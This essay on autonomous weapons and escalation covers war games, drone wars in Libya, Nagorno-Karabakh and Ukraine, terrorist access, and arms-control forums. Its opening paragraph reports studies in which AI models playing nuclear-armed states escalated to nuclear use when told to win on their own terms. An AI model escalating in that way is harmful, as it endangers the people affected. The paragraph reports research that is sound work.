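Newer war games often test AI models as decision-makers, which is a different question from whether autonomous weapons make escalation more likely. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war in two versions of the game but used nuclear weapons in a third, in which the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times. *AI as Strategist*,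 an article listed by RAND, reports that models could still fall into spirals of move and countermove when they were aware of the risk, but it describes its evidence as anecdotal. If such models came to direct military forces, the goals people gave them could affect escalation as much as the speed of the weapons.

### Force without soldiers at risk

Some researchers share Pakistan's view that governments will start wars more readily if they don't have to risk their soldiers' lives. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers reduces the immediate casualties of war, which makes war less politically damaging for governments. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could be cheap and hard to stop. They write that none of these advantages would be radically new alone, but that the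 combination makes a surprise attack more tempting.

A state may respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used wargames to test whether the presence of a crew explains such differences.

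He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis between two invented countries. In every game, a missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four that lost a drone did. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams had favored strikes anyway, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of producing this split. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who favored a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot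 survived.

The result is encouraging, but it concerns a remotely piloted aircraft that someone shoots down. It shows little about an autonomous weapon that kills people by mistake, because the victims' government would have to respond to deaths. The players were also almost all American military personnel, and civilian leaders or other countries' officers might react differently.

Restraint after losing a drone could also encourage more attacks on drones. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether they make war more likely overall depends on the size of each change. Suppose two countries have ten armed incidents a decade, each with a 10 percent chance of growing into a war. They would average one war a decade. If drones triple the number of incidents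 and halve the chance that each one escalates, the average rises to one and a half.

RAND's game, however, suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. The likely reason is that an enemy is less sure a government will fight for its machines than for its people, which is also why Lin-Greenberg's teams stayed calm.

### Is an arms race under way?

Justin Haner and Denise Garcia, in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2019), said yes. They named the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the leading competitors, citing their military investments and ambitions in AI. They expected autonomous weapons to spread quickly and help terrorists and authoritarian rulers.

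Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. In an arms race, he wrote, rivals push each other into unusually fast growth in military spending or forces, but AI accounted for less than 1 percent of American defense spending. He also considered AI a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still feared that competition would lead armies to skimp on testing and speed up combat beyond human control.

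Spending has grown since then. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 gave autonomy its own category for the first time and requested $13.4 billion for it, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. The category made up only a little over 1 percent of the total request of about $1 trillion. It also includes remotely piloted and unarmed machines, so the amount for weapons that choose their own targets must be lower. China publishes no comparable figure.

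There is better evidence that the United States and China are responding to each other. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Laird reported in 2020 that China's military was investing in AI partly because it feared falling a generation behind American forces. If an arms race means build-ups that respond to each other, the two countries are in one that includes autonomous weapons. Scharre's stricter test of abnormal growth is harder to apply, since public budgets don't separate these weapons from other drones.

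### Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

The most famous claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons had hunted retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar there a year earlier. The panel said one of these weapons, a small Turkish attack drone called the Kargu-2, could attack without a data link to its operator. But it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself in that battle, or that one had killed anyone. The manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack.

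In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan relied heavily on Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which people fly remotely. It also used the Israeli Harop, a munition that circles over an area and dives into its target. The Harop can home in on radar signals by itself, or an operator can guide it by video. Published footage of the strikes does not show that it chose targets by itself.

The war in Nagorno-Karabakh is better evidence about uncrewed weapons in general. Lin-Greenberg cites scholars who think drones make frozen conflicts easier to reopen, and Azerbaijan retook land it had lost in the 1990s. But it lost nearly 3,000 soldiers in six weeks, so going to war with drones still meant heavy casualties.

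The war in Ukraine has produced the most experience with partial autonomy. Pilots steer most small attack drones by video, and jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears its target. Both armies have responded with terminal guidance, in which a person picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A drone that only follows a target chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon system, although a software change might turn it into one.

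David Hambling reported in *New Scientist* in October 2023 that, according to the developer, Ukraine had used Saker Scout drones on a small scale to find and attack Russian equipment without human oversight. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. These claims of autonomous targeting are more direct than the one from Libya, but they come from a developer and from one of the warring sides.

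The war supports the argument that combat creates pressure to delegate decisions to machines, though the main cause so far has been jamming rather than fear of a rival's faster decisions. Both sides also get around jamming by flying drones on long fiber-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control. Russia, which Laird had expected to invest elsewhere, now builds attack drones in huge numbers, and each army quickly copies the other's improvements. But the two countries were already at war, so their rivalry is weak evidence about whether autonomous weapons would start a war. Neither has fielded the kind of fully autonomous swarms that Altmann and Sauer feared would trigger each other.

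## Could international rules keep these weapons from terrorists and restrain rivals?

International rules could make it harder for terrorists to obtain autonomous weapons in large numbers, but probably couldn't stop them from getting simple ones. Rival states could fairly easily agree to warn each other about exercises and accidents. Limits on how many weapons each may own would be much harder to check.

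### Could a small group attack on a large scale?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because they don't need one operator each. Ten people can fly about ten attack drones by remote control. If the drones find their own targets, the same ten people could in principle launch thousands. Russell and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, dramatized the danger in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that diplomats saw at the CCW in November 2017. A 2015 open letter from the institute had predicted that the weapons would reach terrorists through the black market, since they need no scarce or costly materials.

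Autonomy would spare an attacker only some of the work of a drone attack, as a Ukrainian operation shows. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked several air bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and took a year and a half to prepare. Autonomous drones would have needed fewer pilots, but someone would still have had to buy them, arm them and smuggle them into place. Each purchase gives the police another chance to detect the plot.

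Paul Scharre replied to the film in 2017 that only governments could produce such weapons in the numbers it showed, and that governments had no reason to give them to terrorists. Russell and his colleagues answered that military orders would lead to mass production, and that some of the weapons would then escape military control, as rifles do. If they are right, the danger depends heavily on whether armies buy cheap weapons designed to hunt people. Banning such weapons might protect the public better than measures aimed directly at terrorists.

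### Armed groups' drones so far

Armed groups have mostly used commercial drones or parts, with people in control. Islamic State fighters dropped small explosives from modified hobby drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Hamas used similar drones against Israeli observation posts in October 2023. Other groups have sent drones to fixed coordinates, as the Houthis of Yemen did when they hit Tel Aviv in July 2024. Such drones can fly without a pilot to a target that a person has already chosen.

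The Houthis may have one autonomous weapon, an anti-aircraft missile called the 358, which Iran supplied. American officers examined examples that the US Navy had seized at sea. The missile reportedly circles over an area and looks for aircraft to attack. If that is accurate, a non-state group already has a weapon that selects its own targets, though only within a narrow class, and it got the weapon from a government.

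Recent warnings are less specific. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that a counter-terrorism briefing on 11 September was expected to focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms for recruitment and planning. But a group could use AI to plan an attack and then fly the drone by hand. In November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council that AI capabilities for tasks from intelligence gathering to target selection were within reach of non-state armed groups. The article names no group or attack. There is therefore still little public evidence that terrorists have used weapons that choose human targets. The guidance software that both armies use in Ukraine could change this quickly, because it is cheap and many people now know how to use it.

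### Storage, transfers and parts

Secure storage is the least controversial remedy. Governments would have to guard their depots, keep accurate inventories, report thefts, and fit locks so that only authorized crews could activate the weapons. But enemies can still capture depots in a war. Iraq's prime minister said the army lost about 2,300 Humvees when Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014. Locks would help in such cases, but commanders might disable them beforehand so that any replacement crew could fire the weapons at once. Software is harder to guard because a thief can copy it without leaving a gap in the inventory.

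At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, REAIM (2026), governments called for protection against data manipulation, including by terrorist groups. Such protection would make it harder to sabotage an army's weapons, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist group from acquiring its own.

The CCW contains two precedents for banning transfers. Governments could accept a total ban on transferring blinding lasers in 1995 because it covered only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, which armies had barely begun to field. Many armies already want autonomous weapons, so a more realistic model is the protocol on mines, which allows transfers only to states and their agencies. It also bars parties from supplying anti-personnel mines to a state outside the protocol unless that state agrees to apply the same rules.

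Security Council Resolution 1373 of 2001 already requires every state to cut off weapons supplies to terrorists. In 2017 the Council specified that this included drones and their components. But governments disagree about who is a terrorist. A rule modeled on the mines protocol would avoid that disagreement, because the seller would only have to check whether the buyer was a state. Governments that arm rebels abroad would probably resist such a rule, because it would bar those transfers too.

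A transfer ban would also need enforcement, such as checks on where weapons go after delivery. The Security Council banned arms supplies to the Houthis in 2015, but UN investigators kept finding Iranian-made weapons in Yemen. Iran isn't a party to the CCW, so a new protocol would not bind it unless it chose to join.

Export controls on parts could slow groups that want large numbers of drones. Exporters would need licenses for sensitive components and would have to check their buyers. But the same cameras, motors and chips go into toys, farm equipment and phones. When Ukrainian specialists took 52 components out of an Iranian Shahed attack drone, 40 appeared to come from American companies, despite long-standing sanctions on Iran. A terrorist group needs far fewer parts than an army and can buy them in small lots, which officials would be less likely to notice.

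### Limits on types and numbers

Limits on weapons work best when inspectors can see and count the weapons. In the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, NATO and the Warsaw Pact capped their tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and allowed inspectors to check the numbers. But even limits that inspectors can check depend on governments wanting to keep them, and Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left the treaty in 2023.

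Inspectors can count drones too, but they can't tell from the outside which ones are autonomous. Suppose a treaty allows each of the desert rivals 500 autonomous drones, and one has those 500 plus 5,000 remotely piloted drones of the same model. It could install the autonomous software on the other 5,000 within days. An effective cap would have to cover every drone of that size and range, whether a person or software chose its targets. Armies that depend on remotely piloted drones would then have to give some up, and few would agree to that while a neighbor was arming.

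In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested another approach, in which armies would keep sealed electronic records of which person approved each attack and give inspectors a short code computed from each record. If an attack later seemed suspicious, the army would hand over the record, and any alteration would produce a different code. This could reveal tampering without exposing every operation to an enemy. But an army could make a false record from the start, or keep no records for some of its drones. The method also checks attacks only after they happen, so it would do little to reassure generals who fear losing their launchers in the first half hour of a war.

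A ban on weapons that target people would be somewhat easier to police than a numerical cap. Inspectors would struggle to find forbidden software, but victims, wreckage and video could provide evidence of its use. Limits on location are even easier to check. If a country agreed to keep its drone launch trucks 200 kilometers from the border, its neighbor could look for them with satellites, though longer-range drones would make the distance less useful.

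### Notification and hotlines

Confidence-building measures, which are steps to make rivals' behavior more predictable, are less demanding for governments. REAIM recommends that states voluntarily share their policies on military AI, hold joint tabletop exercises, and consider visits to each other's facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. In the Security Council in November 2026, Guterres also asked for direct channels to prevent miscalculation, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

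India and Pakistan have long experience of such arrangements. In 1991 they agreed to give notice of large military exercises and to keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometers from each other's airspace. The list of aircraft doesn't include armed drones, because they did not exist then, but the two governments could add them without involving anyone else. Their heads of military operations also have a hotline, and in May 2025 they agreed on a ceasefire by telephone after four days of fighting with missiles and drones.

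A hotline helps only if governments use it. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and publicly admitted the mistake two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. A government can also abuse notification by announcing an exercise to hide preparations for an attack, as Russia did before invading Ukraine in 2022.

In the desert case, the owner could warn its neighbor before moving or testing the drones, so that the neighbor's generals wouldn't mistake a test for an attack. A phone call would come too late to stop two swarms from exchanging fire within seconds, but it might prevent further fighting if each government believed the other's account of the accident. Neither measure would reduce the number of launchers the drones could destroy, so the neighbor would still have a reason to arm.

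### Human control over nuclear launch

Governments agree most readily on human control when the weapons are nuclear. On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the preamble to UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Their statement was short and included no way to check compliance.

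In December 2025, the Assembly went further and demanded that people keep control of the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not initiate on their own a decision to use the weapons. Its concerns included false outputs from AI and less time for leaders to respond.

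The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Their reasons suggest that they objected more to the text and the Assembly's role than to the principle. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, from the Singaporean international studies school RSIS, reports that Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, the United Kingdom and France complained that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems, and China gave similar reasons. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks.

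Pakistan raised this point again in the Security Council debate of 24 November 2026. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons and that states must never use AI to target nuclear command systems, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026) reports. Guterres told the same meeting that the launch decision "must rest with human beings alone". The Council can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto them.

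A rule on launch decisions would address only part of the nuclear danger from autonomous weapons. A president could still personally order a launch because an AI system wrongly reported an attack or because conventional drones were destroying the country's missiles. Pakistan's second demand deals more directly with such drone attacks, which Burgess Laird imagined in Kaliningrad. But some command networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An army that promised not to target those networks with AI might have to spare important conventional headquarters too, and its enemy would have reason to put more headquarters on the protected networks.

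### Which forum could do what?

| Forum | Participation | How it reaches decisions | Subject | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties | Consensus | Conventional weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects | Iran, North Korea |
| Treaty negotiated elsewhere | Any willing state | Negotiators could allow votes | Open | Probably the United States, Russia and Israel |
| UN General Assembly | 193 members | Majority vote, not binding | Any security question | None, but several powers vote against |
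| REAIM, 2026 document | 45 endorsers | Voluntary endorsement | All military AI | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |
| Political Declaration | 58 endorsers in November 2024 | Voluntary endorsement | Military AI and autonomy | China, Russia, India, Pakistan |

The CCW has the advantage of including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. The General Assembly also includes them but can't bind them. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

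The Assembly also discusses military AI more broadly. In June 2026, states and outside organizations met in Geneva for three days to consider what military AI means for peace and security. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls this the first such meeting under UN auspices. The United States had voted against a 2025 resolution on military AI, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

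REAIM began in The Hague in 2023 as a Dutch and South Korean initiative. It can discuss escalation as well as IHL, and companies and researchers attend alongside governments. But its support has fallen. More than 50 countries endorsed its first document and more than 60 its second, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed at first. The number of signatories later grew to 45, including Pakistan, France, the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

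China had endorsed the first document, and the United States had endorsed the first two. The 2026 text left out human control over nuclear weapons, which the 2024 document had included. RSIS notes that the summit ended with no indication whether there would be a fourth.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit. Endorsing governments agree to conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them, train their crews, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These practices could prevent some accidental attacks. But the declaration does not limit the number or sale of weapons, and a later version omits the first version's paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons. China and Russia have not joined, so the declaration does little to restrain the rivalries that worry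 the United States most.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could have stronger rules. Governments agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, after the CCW had adopted only restrictions. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the ban. In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it, citing the threat from Russia. A government may keep to a humanitarian ban that its rival rejects while it feels fairly safe, but that ban would do little to restrain the rival.

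### Fragmented rules or a veto for every state

Several governments fear that work in many forums will fragment the rules. If one treaty defined an autonomous weapon more broadly than another, states could choose whichever obligations suited them. Small countries would also struggle to send experts to every meeting. In September 2026 Russia told the CCW's preparatory committee that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be "counterproductive", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye also prefers the CCW and its consensus rule.

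Pakistan worries about fragmentation for a different reason. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that governance should take place in UN forums open to every country, so that a few governments and companies don't decide for the rest (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). This position is compatible with Pakistan's proposal to split the work between the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament, but the Conference also works by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since the 1990s.

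Critics of the CCW reply that consensus gives every state a veto. Løvold points out that the parties adopted their last protocol in 2003. In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed negotiations on a draft protocol by 2028. Less than a month later, the conference agreed only to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Russia's opposition had weakened the agreement, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News.

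Governments have previously got around a veto on an arms treaty without renegotiating it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires exporters to consider whether weapons might help someone commit terrorism. Supporters took the finished text to the UN General Assembly a few days later, and it passed by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia, India and Pakistan have stayed out, and the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

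Using several forums would do less harm if they used the same definitions, and the elements text now provides a common starting point. Some rules also need more states than others. A ban on supplying armed groups needs very wide membership, because one willing supplier can defeat it. The two countries in the desert could sign an agreement on drone exercises and hotlines by themselves.
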